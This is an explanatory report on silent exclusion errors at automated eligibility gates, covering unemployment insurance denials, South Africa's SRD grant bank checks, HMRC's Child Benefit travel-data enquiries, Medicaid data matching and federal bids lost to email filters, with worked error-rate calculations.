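# Silent exclusion errors at automated eligibility gates and how models should abstain

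## What an eligibility gate does and when its errors are silent

An eligibility gate is an automated step early in a process that decides whether a case, such as a person, bid, post or web page, goes forward. For example, unemployment agencies compare a claimant's wages with a legal minimum, procurement portals check that a bid is complete before an evaluator opens it, and online platforms use a filter to score a post before other users can see it. A case is eligible if it meets the criteria that the process exists to apply.

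An eligibility gate can accept a claimant who does not qualify or reject one who does. Somebody may later notice a wrongful acceptance because money was paid out. A wrongful rejection is harder to notice because it leads to no payment, no file for a caseworker and often no complaint. A silent exclusion is a wrongful rejection that no person reviews and that does not show up in the operator's normal records.

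### From application to verdict

*Workers Denied*, a brief for the National Employment Law Project (O'Rourke, 2025), describes the wage test that workers in the United States have to pass when they lose a job and file for unemployment insurance. The state agency checks whether the wages that employers reported for a "base period" meet the state's minimum. The base period is typically the first four of the last five completed quarters. If the wages meet the minimum, the claim can go on to questions about why the job ended and whether the worker is looking for another. If they don't, the agency issues a "monetary denial".

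A computer can do this sum correctly without help, but the wage data may be wrong. If the employer wrongly treated the worker as an independent contractor, the wages are missing from the report and the total is too low for someone who earned enough. The rule can also be incomplete. Most states let a worker who fails the first test qualify on more recent quarters, but in those states only 39% of the claimants who failed on wages received a decision on that second test.

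Other gates replace the sum with a score. Chien, Roberts and Ustun (2023) describe the usual form in *Algorithmic Censoring in Dynamic Learning Systems*, using a lender as the example. A model takes an applicant's features *x* and estimates the probability *p̂*(*x*) that the applicant will repay. The lender approves the loan if and only if *p̂*(*x*) > *ρ*. The score comes from data, but the lender chooses the threshold *ρ*, and raising it in a bad year can shut out a whole group of good borrowers even if the model stays the same.

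A language model can also act as the gate, reading the rules and facts and writing a verdict. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested several models on rules with nested exceptions, of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 scenarios right on an invented spacecraft certification law. In all seven errors it rejected a case that qualified, and it got each of the seven wrong again in all ten reruns, so asking again would not have helped an applicant. A prompt telling the model to consider exemptions separately cut the wrongful rejections from seven to four but added 20 wrongful acceptances. By April most of the original failures had gone, under the same model name and with no announced change, so an operator who tested the gate in March was running a different one a month later. The three researchers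 work for Aethis, which has a rival rule-based product, and they designed the scenarios to probe a weak spot.

A model can accept, reject or abstain. When it abstains, it leaves the case undecided and sends it to another step, such as a human reviewer. Ideally, it abstains whenever the expected harm from a mistake outweighs the burden of the review.

### Two errors and two rates

A wrongful rejection is an eligible case that the gate turns away, and a wrongful acceptance is an ineligible case that it lets through. *Targeting Error Measurement*, a guidance note from the UN's World Food Programme (WFP), makes the same distinction, describing targeting errors as excluding eligible people or including ineligible ones. In its advice on monitoring, WFP also separates design errors, where the criteria themselves miss vulnerable people, from implementation errors, where staff or systems misapply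 the criteria. A wrongful rejection is an implementation error. Fixing the gate will not help a hungry household that falls outside the criteria, because the fault lies in the criteria.

People can also miss out on a benefit without being rejected at a gate. *Can We Automate the Safety Net?*, by Scheffler, Jurow Kleiman and Hammond, estimates that roughly 7 million eligible Americans a year go without the main food assistance programme and another 5 million do not claim the Earned Income Tax Credit. Some of them applied unsuccessfully, while others never learned of the programme or gave up on the forms. *Revisiting Targeting in Social Assistance*, a World Bank book, describes a family that falls into poverty a few days before a survey and has not yet applied for anything. The survey data will show an "exclusion error" although nobody has wrongly found the family ineligible. Take-up figures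 therefore do not measure how many people were wrongly rejected.

Suppose 100,000 people apply, 60,000 of them are eligible, and the gate rejects 5% of the eligible applicants and 90% of the ineligible ones.

| | Gate accepts | Gate rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible | 57,000 | 3,000 | 60,000 |
| Ineligible | 4,000 | 36,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | 61,000 | 39,000 | 100,000 |

The gate decides 93,000 cases correctly, so it is 93% accurate. Its wrongful-rejection rate, the share of all eligible cases that it rejects, is 3,000 out of 60,000, or 5%. This is a qualified applicant's risk of being rejected. The wrong share of rejections, the share of all rejected cases that were eligible, is 3,000 out of 39,000, or 7.7%. An auditor wants this figure because it means that about one rejected file in 13 belongs to someone who qualified.

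The two rates can move apart a long way, because the wrong share of rejections depends on who applies as well as on how the gate behaves. Write *e* for the eligible share of applicants, *r* for the wrongful-rejection rate and *s* for the share of ineligible cases that the gate rejects. Then

wrong share of rejections = *er* / (*er* + (1 − *e*)*s*).

If 90,000 of the 100,000 applicants are eligible, the same gate rejects 4,500 eligible people and 9,000 ineligible ones, so a third of its rejections are wrong. The wrongful-rejection rate is still 5%, and accuracy rises to 94.5%. If only 20,000 applicants are eligible, the gate wrongly rejects 1,000 people out of 73,000 rejections, or 1.4%, and accuracy falls to 91%. An operator who looked only at accuracy would prefer the first case, even though a much larger share of its rejections are wrong.

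Accuracy also does not distinguish wrongful rejections from wrongful acceptances. A gate would score the same 93% whether all 7,000 of its errors were eligible people it rejected or ineligible people it accepted.

Improper denials have been measured in American unemployment insurance, where federal rules require states to re-investigate random samples of denied claims. O'Rourke reports that between 9% and 19% of all denials over ten years were improper. For monetary denials in 2023, the national figure was 11.26% of an estimated 1.43 million, or about 161,000 claims. Georgia's figure was 34.81%, but it comes from a sample of only 146 cases and reflects the state's own wage rules, so it is a poor basis for ranking states. These percentages give the share of denials that were improper, not the chance that an eligible worker is denied. Calculating that chance also requires the number of eligible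 workers whose claims were approved.

### Several gates in a row

Few processes have a single gate. *Fair Pipelines* (2017) describes a "filtering pipeline", in which only the cases approved at one stage reach the next. *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (2019) adds that later stages typically have more information about each candidate than earlier ones, and that no one knows who was a good candidate until the end. The first stage therefore typically affects the most people and uses the least information about each.

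Suppose that three gates in a row each pass 95% of the eligible cases that reach them. Of the 60,000 eligible applicants, 57,000 pass the first gate, 54,150 the second and about 51,440 the third. Together the gates pass 85.7% of eligible applicants (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95) and reject about 8,560. Even a panel of perfect human judges at the end of the line could not recover them, because each stage chooses only among the cases it receives. Recovering them requires a route back in, such as an appeal or a second review of rejected cases.

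The compounded loss depends on whether the gates make the same mistakes. If all three use the same faulty wage record, they would turn away the same people, and the total loss would be the 3,000 people the first gate rejects. If each gate would turn away a different 5% of the original 60,000, the total would be 9,000. An operator who knows only that every gate "passes 95%" cannot tell these cases apart.

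If each gate in such a chain also lets through 10% of the ineligible cases that reach it, the 40,000 ineligible applicants shrink to 4,000, then 400, then 40. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people who pass all three gates are ineligible. Quality control that inspects only accepted cases will therefore find almost nothing wrong, even though the share of rejections that are wrong has risen from 7.7% to about 17.6% across the three gates.

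### Which errors come to light

A wrongful acceptance leaves evidence. The agency has a payment in its ledger and a recipient it will deal with again, the lender has a loan that is not repaid, and the buyer has a contractor who cannot deliver. Governments also search for these errors. The Congressional Research Service's *Improper Payments* (2026) explains that US law requires federal agencies to publish statistically valid estimates of improper payments for every programme at significant risk of them, and to try to recover overpayments where the effort pays for itself. The reported total for fiscal 2025 was $186 billion, including payments that agencies could not confirm as either correct or incorrect.

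In U.S. unemployment insurance, wrong payments have received more attention than wrong denials. According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*, the programme's data on paid claims go back to January 1988, while its checks on denied claims began in August 2001. When a payment is wrong, investigators work out what the claimant should have received. O'Rourke notes that the annual report on denials does not estimate how much wrongly refused workers lost in benefits. The nearest estimate comes from a 1998 pilot study, which put the loss at over 3% of all regular state benefits paid.

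An operator learns of a wrongful rejection only if something brings it to their attention. Human review is the most direct way, but in many processes people read only the cases that the gate has passed, so even careful review can't catch wrongful rejections.

A person affected by an error can object only if they know about the decision. A refused claimant usually gets a letter, but a supplier whose bid a portal drops, or the owner of a web page that a filter leaves out of a collection, may never learn that there was a decision. Notice without reasons is not much better. A worker who is told only that her wages were too low cannot tell that one employer is missing from the total.

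Nobody can re-examine rejected cases if the operator's system deletes them, and even the records it keeps may contain too little detail to expose a mistake. Insurers that sell plans on HealthCare.gov, the US government's insurance marketplace, must report their reasons for denying claims. The most common reason was "other", at 36%, according to *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024* (2026), an analysis by the health policy research group KFF. The published data do not link the reasons to the services denied.

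Rejection usually prevents the later events that could show whether it was a mistake. A lender never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Learning theorists call this problem "apple tasting", and in the version that *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) sets out, a learner receives the true label only when it predicts 1. Data with this gap, known as selective labels, can make a bad gate look good. Chien and colleagues simulated a lender whose first training data contained no good borrowers from a group that made up 15% of applicants. The model never approved anyone from that group, despite repeated retraining. On the data that the lender could see, it ranked applicants slightly better than a model with representative training data (0.811 against 0.795, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). On an unbiased sample, it ranked them much worse (0.660 against 0.756). In benefits,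 even an acceptance may reveal little about whether the decision was correct, because whether a claimant later finds work has no bearing on whether she had earned enough to qualify.

The remaining way to detect errors is through appeals, which exist as a formal right far more often than they work in practice. The best data come from American health insurance, although they cover denials by people as well as by machines. KFF found that patients on HealthCare.gov plans appealed fewer than 1% of about 85 million denied in-network claims in 2024, and that insurers upheld 66% of the denials they reconsidered. In an earlier KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to take a denial to a government agency or an independent medical expert.

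Appeals are more common in Medicare Advantage, the private version of the public insurance for older Americans, where insurers often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that 11.5% of denials were appealed and that 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least in part. For 2025, MedCity News (2026) cites KFF figures showing that insurers overturned about 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 47% in Medicaid managed care, the privately run plans for people on low incomes. The American Medical Association's *OIG reports blast prior authorization use in Medicare Advantage* cites a government inspector's finding that insurers reversed 95% of the appealed denials of admission to skilled nursing facilities. The inspector was therefore concerned about the denials that nobody appealed.

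The worry is fair, but the overturn rate does not show how large the problem is. People with strong cases and determined doctors are probably more likely to appeal, and some appeals succeed because new paperwork arrives. Even if every appeal in 2024 was decided correctly, the successful ones would show that 9.3% of all Medicare Advantage denials were at least partly wrong (11.5% × 80.7%), and the failed ones that 2.2% were right. The other 88.5% of denials were not appealed, so the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9.3% to 97.8%.

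The gap is wider where appeals are rare. If 1% of the 3,000 wrongly rejected applicants in the worked example appealed and all of them won, the operator would record 30 errors among 39,000 rejections, a rate of under 0.1% compared with the true 7.7%. The other 2,970 would be silent exclusions. Checking a random sample of rejected cases would correct the percentage, but most of the wrongly rejected applicants would stay rejected because their cases would not be in the sample. For example, the 2023 figure for monetary denials in unemployment insurance is based on 7,469 sampled cases out of 1.43 million.

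## Benefit checks that treat mismatched data as ineligibility

Data matching means comparing a person's record with another database and acting on the differences. A benefits agency cannot directly observe whether a claimant has work, money or a home in the country, so it asks a tax office, a bank or a border authority for records that usually indicate these things. If the records suggest that the claimant is ineligible, the agency refuses the claim or stops the payments. The method is cheap and catches real fraud and error, but people can also lose a benefit because of an entry in another organisation's files that they have never seen.

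### How a mismatch becomes a rejection

The agency sends a list of names and identity numbers to the organisation that holds the other database. That organisation looks for the same people and sends back a flag, such as "has an employer" or "abroad for more than 12 weeks". The agency then applies a rule to the flag to reach a decision.

The record that gets an applicant flagged may be out of date. *Digital Profiteers (Part One)* (May, 2026) reports an interview with Brenton van Vrede, who manages grant operations at South Africa's social security agency, SASSA. He said that the tax records SASSA used could be 18 months behind, and that employers did not always update the unemployment insurance records. Someone who had lost a job could still appear employed a year or more later. He admitted that "a lot of people got excluded that should not have been excluded."

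Even an up-to-date record can lead to a wrong decision if the rule treats a proxy as proof. Money arriving in a bank account may be a loan rather than income, and a name on an airline's passenger list does not prove that the person flew.

Gaps in the data can do the same damage when the agency treats a missing entry as a "no". The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC, the British tax authority, tried to find parents who had moved abroad but still claimed Child Benefit. The data match covered only flights, so a parent who flew out and came home by ferry had no recorded return journey and appeared to have emigrated.

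Software may also apply the wrong rule to accurate data. In 2023, about 30 American states found that their systems for renewing Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, checked eligibility for whole households when federal rules required them to check each person separately.

Appeals, which should catch all of these errors, will catch very few if the agency reruns the same check on the same data.

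A small error rate matters more when a check is repeated. Suppose a monthly check wrongly flags 2% of eligible recipients, chosen independently at random each month. Over a year, about 21.5% of eligible recipients (1 − 0.98¹²) would lose at least one payment. If the check flagged the same people every month, only 2% would lose payments, but they would lose all twelve.

### South Africa's relief grant

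South Africa introduced the Social Relief of Distress grant in May 2020, during the pandemic, for unemployed adults aged 18 to 59. It paid R350 a month and now pays R370, about US$23. The South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) took electronic applications from the start because of the lockdown. New regulations in April 2022 required people to apply electronically, according to Twala (2025), the High Court judge who heard a challenge to the scheme in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*.

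SASSA compares each application with its own list of grant recipients, the government payroll, and the records of the unemployment insurance fund, the student aid scheme and the tax service. Van Vrede told May's colleagues that SASSA then sends a file to the banks, which add up all the money that came into each account and report whether the total is above the income limit, now R624. SASSA repeats this every month for as long as a person receives the grant. Van Vrede thought errors were unlikely because the program only adds up deposits.

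The bank check probably adds up the money an applicant receives correctly, but it wrongly treats the total as income. Buhle Sibya, an unemployed mother in KwaZulu-Natal, lost her Social Relief of Distress (SRD) grant in January 2023 because the check had found additional income. She told the High Court that the only money she had received was R1,000 towards her mother's burial. The Institute for Economic Justice's *IEJSERI Submission to DSD on SRD Amendments* (2022) mentions applicants who received late grant payments from the South African Social Security Agency (SASSA) and then failed the next check because those payments had pushed them over the limit.

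The rule can also wrongly approve people. Under the South African government's *Regulations Relating to COVID-19 Social Relief of Distress, 2022*, a person with several bank accounts passes if each account is separately below the limit. Someone who receives R600 in each of two accounts therefore qualifies, even though the rule rejects a person who holds R700 for a neighbour in a single account.

*Systemic exclusion from a South African social assistance transfer* (Howson, Baduza and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what the banks were counting. It reports a survey of people on low incomes who had missed the grant in at least one of three months from December 2023 to February 2024. SASSA gave "alternative income" as its reason for 71% of the rejections. The researchers sorted 230 transfers to people who had failed the bank check by purpose. They classed 109 as ad hoc donations, many of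 them possibly from within the same household, and 51 as money received on someone else's behalf. Only 31 were pay for work. One respondent had lent her account to her mother, who sewed clothes for church members. Another had borrowed from a moneylender to buy food for Christmas.

These researchers work for the Institute for Economic Justice, which brought the court case. They selected people who had missed a payment and relied on what those people said about their own means. The survey is good evidence of how the bank check goes wrong, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often that happens.

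The most quoted estimate of how often this happens dates from October 2021, when researchers at the University of Cape Town, working with the Treasury, estimated that the system falsely rejected about 35% of eligible claimants, or 4.5 million out of 13 million. They inferred this from the age of the unemployment data, which were one to two years old, and from how quickly South Africans move in and out of jobs. Nobody re-examined rejected files to get the figure, and it predates the routine use of bank checks. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by the time the case reached the appeal court in 2026, the applicants' lawyer was saying that up to 33% "of applicants" were wrongly excluded, which is a share of a different and larger group than eligible claimants.

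The same lawyer said that rejected applicants filed a million appeals a month and that 99% were refused. In the survey by Howson and colleagues, 84% of those who had applied under the current rules had appealed at least once, and 5.3% had ever won. Appeals rarely succeeded because the regulations barred applicants from submitting new evidence, so SASSA's system reran the same bank and database checks. Sibya, for example, could not have told anyone about the funeral. The low success rate is therefore not evidence that the original decisions were sound.

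The state's lawyers answered that SASSA tells applicants why it rejected them and that applicants can correct the relevant database. This may help a worker whose former employer never reported that she left, but it does not help a person rejected because of a gift, since the bank record of that deposit is already accurate.

### How much of the fall in recipients the checks explain

Twala's monthly figures show that approvals fell by about half, from 10.9 million in March 2022 to 5.6 million in April. *SRD extension redesign and repurposing for poverty reduction* (2024) also puts the number of recipients in March at close to 11 million. Accounts of the case often cite a larger fall, from 16 million recipients to 5.6 million by 2022. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026), by the legal scholar Mark Gaffley, attributes that fall to the updated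 digital application process. Those two numbers are not comparable, because the 16 million comes from a loose statement in Twala's judgment about how many people benefited in the early stages.

That April, the government moved the grant under a different law, and everyone had to apply again. It set an income limit of R350; previously, it had applied a limit only on appeal, at R595. It made the bank check decisive whenever the bank and the databases disagreed. It also dropped the requirement that applicants be unemployed.

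| Month | Applications | Approvals | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | 15.8 million | 10.9 million | 69% |
| April 2022 | 8.1 million | 5.6 million | 69% |
| June 2022 | 11.4 million | 5.2 million | 46% |
| March 2023 | 14 million | 8.3 million | 59% |

The approval rate was the same in March and April, so the first fall in approvals came entirely from a drop in applications. Applications had opened only in the last full week of April, which explains part of that drop (Damons, 2022, *Seven million people have applied for the R350 grant since Saturday*). By June, more people had applied, but SASSA approved fewer than half of them. If it had approved 69% of the June applicants, it would have approved about 7.9 million people. By this rough estimate, fewer applications account for about 3.0 million of the 5.7 million approvals lost between March and June, and the lower approval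 rate accounts for the other 2.7 million.

Bad matching did not exclude all of those 2.7 million people. In SAnews' *Social Development proposes amendment to R350 SRD grant regulations*, the government attributed the fall to the new regulations, including bank checks against the R350 limit, and GroundUp (2022) reported that the low limit was to blame. After Black Sash, a civil society group, went to court, the government raised the limit to R624 in August 2022. It also stopped treating the bank check as final, according to the Mail & Guardian. Approvals had climbed back to 8.3 million by the following March, although the bank checks continued, so the low limit probably explains a good part of the fall. A person with R500 a month in June 2022 was over the limit, and SASSA applied the rule correctly when it rejected her, even if the rule was harsh. None of these totals separates wrongful rejections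 from correct ones.

The approval rate leaves out people who never applied. A quarter of the survey respondents who had never received the grant in its current form had not applied, and on average 70% of those non-applicants were eligible in any given month. A better bank check would not help the non-applicants who did not know how to apply, or the 14.6% who had no device to apply on.

### The judgment and the appeal

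On 23 January 2025 Twala ruled for the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, a campaign group. He held that SASSA must accept applications at its offices as well as online. He defined income as money a person receives regularly from work, business or investments, and financial support as regular money to which the person has a legal right. A one-off gift therefore counts as neither. He struck down the provisions for database and bank checks, as well as the ban on new evidence in appeals. He also found the grant's value and income limit too low and ordered the minister to produce a plan for raising them, but left the new amounts to the government.

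Twala also concluded that the government kept the bank check to reduce the number of beneficiaries. The government estimated that 18.3 million people had too little money to support themselves, but it budgeted for only 10.5 million. The Treasury denied this motive and described the checks as ordinary protection against fraud and waste. If the checks are merely inaccurate, better data would let more eligible people through, but if the budget fixes the number of recipients, the pressure to exclude people would remain even after SASSA corrected one source of wrongful rejections.

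The government appealed, which suspended the orders, and the Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026. Damons (2026), in *South Africa*, reports that the Treasury estimated the changes would cost up to R139 billion a year and argued that the High Court had intruded on the government's power to decide spending. That estimate depends on how far the grant and the income limit rise, so it does not measure what accurate checks would cost. The lawyer for SASSA and the social development department said that manually processing about 15 million people would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude applicants, but said the appeal process was the remedy. The state had already conceded in the High Court that this process was too narrow.

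SASSA could let the bank check approve everyone below the limit and ask only the others what the deposit was. This would avoid interviewing 15 million people every month, which no agency could do. The workload would still be heavy, and the million appeals a month give a rough idea of its size, but a short question about one deposit takes less work than a full application.

The judges pressed the state on the online-only rule. One asked why SASSA's offices could not help people too poor to buy a phone. The court reserved its judgment and had not ruled by 25 November 2026. *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026) reported that day that the government was holding back a planned basic income policy until the court ruled. About 8 million people receive the grant, which now runs until March 2028.

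SASSA is expanding its bank checks without waiting for the ruling. Its contracts with six banks run until July 2027 and also cover child support, disability and old-age grants, with a check every six months. In *SRD appeal hearing set for 25 August* (2026), the Institute for Economic Justice accuses the Treasury of using budget conditions to push SASSA into this expansion.

### Britain's Child Benefit enquiries

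HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families and estimates that it overpaid £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of the total. A parent who claims for a newborn may not hear from HMRC again until the child is 16, so a family that moves abroad can easily keep receiving the money. In 2024 HMRC tested a way to find such families by sending the Home Office details of 200,000 randomly chosen claimants. The Home Office identified those whose travel records suggested an absence of 12 weeks or more.

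HMRC knew that the travel data were weak. They came mainly from details that airlines collect before departure, so they included people who had cancelled a trip. Experienced staff therefore checked the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers deduct income tax, for signs that claimants were still employed in Britain. This check removed 12% of the matches before HMRC contacted anyone. HMRC then opened 3,656 enquiries, suspended payment in every case, and found 61% of those claimants ineligible.

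The full rollout began in August 2025 with three changes. The experienced staff were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary workers. It judged the PAYE check too complicated for them and moved it to the end of the enquiry, after the suspension. Parents who had travelled to most European countries now received a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions. The travel data also covered five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this change and noticed it only after the rollout began. Operational staff had agreed the first two changes at a workshop, with no formal assessment of the risk to eligible parents.

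By October HMRC had opened 23,794 enquiries and stopped payment in all of them. The National Audit Office compared the results with the pilot, counting the PAYE removals in both.

| Outcome | Pilot | First rollout |
|---|---|---|
| Matches investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed by the PAYE check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
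| Still open in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |

In the pilot, 1,411 of the 3,656 parents who lost their payments (39%) were eligible. In the rollout, 14,156 of 23,794 (59%) were, if everyone whom the late PAYE check cleared is counted as eligible. Running that check before suspending payments would have spared about 5,300 families the suspension. The check's timing cannot explain why the ineligible share fell from 54% to 38%, because the figures for both periods include the people the check removed. HMRC attributes the fall to its later decision to let parents confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible claimants through. The longer travel period may also have brought in weaker matches.

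The 38% figure is also uncertain, because HMRC ends payment when a claimant does not reply. Some of the "confirmed ineligible" may therefore be eligible parents who never opened the letter or gave up on the form.

Before the rollout, HMRC had reassured itself that the enquiries would affect less than 1% of all recipients. This was correct, as the 14,156 parents were about 0.2% of the families receiving Child Benefit. But they were also most of the people whose money HMRC had stopped, and HMRC could not have foreseen that from a low rate across all recipients.

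HMRC told the auditors that it had not automated any of these decisions. Staff suspended each payment by hand, but they relied on a data match with known gaps, without the check that had filled some of those gaps in the pilot.

These errors came to light because existing recipients noticed a missing payment. Calls about the enquiries rose from 132 in the week of 15 September to 2,156 in the week of 13 October, and journalists and members of Parliament took up the complaints. HMRC's performance measures focused on how many ineligible claims it found, and its general count of Child Benefit complaints did not rise. A rejected new applicant has no regular payment to miss and may assume that the agency was right. If rejected applicants do not call, the agency will not see a rise in calls that could alert it to the errors.

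HMRC stopped opening enquiries at the end of October. It ran a simpler PAYE check on the open cases and restored 5,327 payments by mid-November, but it could not tell the auditors how long eligible families had waited on average. By April 2026 it had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people.

When HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026, it put the PAYE check back at the beginning and gave parents a month to reply before suspending payments. It added ferry and Channel Tunnel records, shortened the forms, and excluded claimants from Northern Ireland who had travelled to Ireland, since many people there fly out of one country and drive home from the other. It began with 50 new cases a week and later increased that to 100. Most of these changes cost little, and the month's notice is probably the most valuable because HMRC now asks parents about a match before acting on it. Parents who don't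 reply within the month still lose their payments.

HMRC estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million, against the £128 million it had expected for the year, and it still projects savings of £366 million over five years. The £60 million covers about 9,500 ineligible claims, or roughly £6,300 each. That is more than four years of payments for one child, so the estimate probably counts several years of benefit per case. It leaves out the time eligible parents spent proving they lived in Britain.

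### Medicaid renewals and the work requirement

A US Medicaid rule uses data matching mainly to approve people. Before a state asks an enrollee for paperwork, it must try to renew her coverage using data it can already obtain, such as wage records. If the data confirm that she qualifies, the state renews her coverage and tells her. If they don't, it sends her a partly completed form and allows at least 30 days for a reply. Eligible people can still lose coverage if they don't reply. When states reviewed all their enrollees after the pandemic, roughly seven in ten of the people they removed lost coverage for procedural reasons, such as an unreturned form, rather than because the state had found them ineligible.

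The household error of 2023 shows how software can keep this rule from working. Children qualify for Medicaid at higher family incomes than adults do, so the data often confirmed a child's eligibility but not a parent's. When that happened, the faulty systems sent the household a form and removed everyone if it was not returned. After the federal government ordered corrections, states restored coverage to nearly 500,000 people, many of them children.

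States often hire contractors to build these systems, which makes it harder to say who is responsible for an error. The consultancy Deloitte has had eligibility contracts in about half of the states. In January 2024, three advocacy groups asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Deloitte's Texas system, alleging that its faults had caused people to lose Medicaid wrongly. Deloitte rejected the allegations and has argued more generally that states own these systems and decide the policies they apply. Texas had acknowledged in 2023 that it removed tens of thousands of people in error and said it was restoring their coverage.

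In Michigan, where Deloitte also helped build the eligibility system, the rule itself was more clearly at fault. The state automatically disqualified food-aid recipients who matched a police list of outstanding felony warrants. Walter Barry was disqualified although he had committed no crime, because somebody else had used his identity. Michigan argued that it was enforcing a federal ban on aid to fleeing felons. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2016 because a warrant alone does not establish that a person is fleeing. Software that worked perfectly would have made the same mistake, since the state's rule treated the warrant as proof.

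States will soon have to use data matching for a harder task. A law passed in July 2025 requires them, by 1 January 2027, to make most adults who qualify through Medicaid's expansion show 80 hours a month of work, training or community service, or equivalent earnings, unless they are exempt. The federal government can give a state until the end of 2028 if it is making a good-faith effort to comply. Where possible, states must first use available data, including payroll records for work and medical claims for health exemptions. If the data are inconclusive, the state must notify the person and allow 30 days for a response.

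Wage records suit an employee with one steady job. States usually receive them quarterly, and they show earnings but often not hours. They miss most self-employment and all volunteering. Medical claims can also be incomplete, since a person too ill to work may have no recent claims because she could not see a doctor. An automated check can safely exempt or approve the people it finds in these records, but the lack of a match is very little evidence that someone is ineligible.

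Arkansas tried a similar requirement in 2018. It used existing data to excuse most enrollees from reporting, but at first required the rest to report their hours online. About 18,000 people lost coverage before a federal judge stopped the programme in 2019. Yet a later survey suggested that nearly everyone subject to the policy was already working enough or should have been exempt.

The new law also applies to people who are not yet enrolled. They must show that they met the requirement for at least one month before applying, and a state may ask for up to three months. An enrollee who loses coverage by mistake may find out at the pharmacy, but a first-time applicant has no coverage to lose. If her work is missing from the payroll data, the state will learn of its mistake only if she answers the notice or appeals.

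## Bids lost or screened out before evaluators read them

Companies that bid for a government contract expect to wait months for an answer, and when several compete for one contract, most lose. If software drops a bid before evaluators read it, the company hears nothing, which looks much like an ordinary loss.

Bids lost or screened out before evaluation are fairly easy to see in US federal contracting. A bidder who discovers that this happened can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, or sue in the US Court of Federal Claims. Both publish their reasoning, but their decisions cover only the bidders who found out.

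### The gates between a bidder and an evaluator

Federal suppliers register in a government database called the System for Award Management. A solicitation, the document that invites bids and sets the rules for them, may also require the registration to stay continuously active, so a lapse can disqualify an otherwise good bid. Law360's *Judge Denies Protest Of Updated SAM Registration Rule* describes a case in which the Army removed an outdated requirement of this kind, which kept the winning contractor eligible. The contractor was equally able to do the work under either rule, and a judge held that the change promoted competition.

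Many agencies take bids by email. A message typically goes first to a security server that checks for spam, viruses and phishing (emails that trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files). It then passes through one or more internal servers to the contracting officer's mailbox. A bid can stop at any of these points, and a filter may quarantine it without notifying either the bidder or the agency.

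An agency can announce one email size limit and enforce another. In *Federal Acquisition Services Team, LLC v. USA*, Judge Wolski (2016) described a competition in which the US Special Operations Command told bidders to keep the files on any one email to 20 megabytes. Federal Acquisition Services Team (FAST) emailed five files totalling 17.93 megabytes four and a half hours before the deadline. A Defense Department security server measured the email at 24.84 megabytes, and the command's server rejected it as too large. Another bidder had a 15-megabyte file rejected for its size, then submitted it successfully after shrinking it by more than a megabyte.

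Wolski concluded that the government's server had either measured the emails wrongly or enlarged them, but ordinary email encoding also fits the numbers. Email software usually encodes attachments in Base64, which writes every three bytes as four characters and adds line breaks, making the message about 37% larger than its files. Files totaling 17.93 megabytes would then produce a message of about 24.5 megabytes, and a 20-megabyte limit on the message would leave room for only about 14.6 megabytes of files. FAST's expert had estimated that encoding added no more than one megabyte, and the judge believed him. Whichever explanation is right, the instructions misled bidders, and the contracting officer admitted that she had never tested whether the mailbox would accept 20 megabytes.

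Once a bid has arrived, software can check it against the solicitation's instructions. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* separates tools that apply fixed rules, such as page limits or required attachments, from generative AI that summarises proposals or recommends strengths and weaknesses. Fixed rules are easier to explain and test, but they can still reject a good bid, for instance if the software counts a cover sheet that the solicitation exempts from the page limit.

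### Blue Glacier's missing bid

In November 2015 a mail filter at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a bank regulator within the US Treasury, apparently misidentified a bid for cybersecurity services as phishing. The timeline below comes from GAO's *Blue Glacier Management Group, Inc* (2016).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 October 2015 | The regulator invites small businesses to bid by email and warns them to make sure that their bids arrive. |
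| Before the deadline | Blue Glacier emails a question to the address for bids and asks for confirmation. The agency confirms receipt three days later. |
| 9 November, 10:55 am | Blue Glacier emails its bid, in two attachments within the size limit, and again asks for confirmation. |
| 9 November, 1:55 pm | A Treasury network sends an email from Blue Glacier on to the regulator. It never reaches the mailbox. |
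| 9 November, 2:00 pm | The deadline passes. Five bids have arrived, and the contract specialist confirms each one. Blue Glacier hears nothing. |
| About 9 December | The regulator's system deletes the filter log and the blocked message, both after 30 days. |
| 29 January 2016 | Blue Glacier asks how the competition is going. The specialist does not reply because she does not recognise the company as a bidder. |
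| 26 February | Blue Glacier phones and learns that the agency has no bid from it. It sends the bid again, and the filter blocks it again. Two test emails without attachments get through. |
| 30 June | GAO denies Blue Glacier's protest. |

Nobody can be certain that the filter blocked the original bid, because the log that would have recorded it expired about seven weeks before Blue Glacier's first enquiry. A prompt answer in January would not have preserved the log. The regulator's deputy chief information officer inferred the block from the February attempt, when the same attachments triggered the anti-phishing rule.

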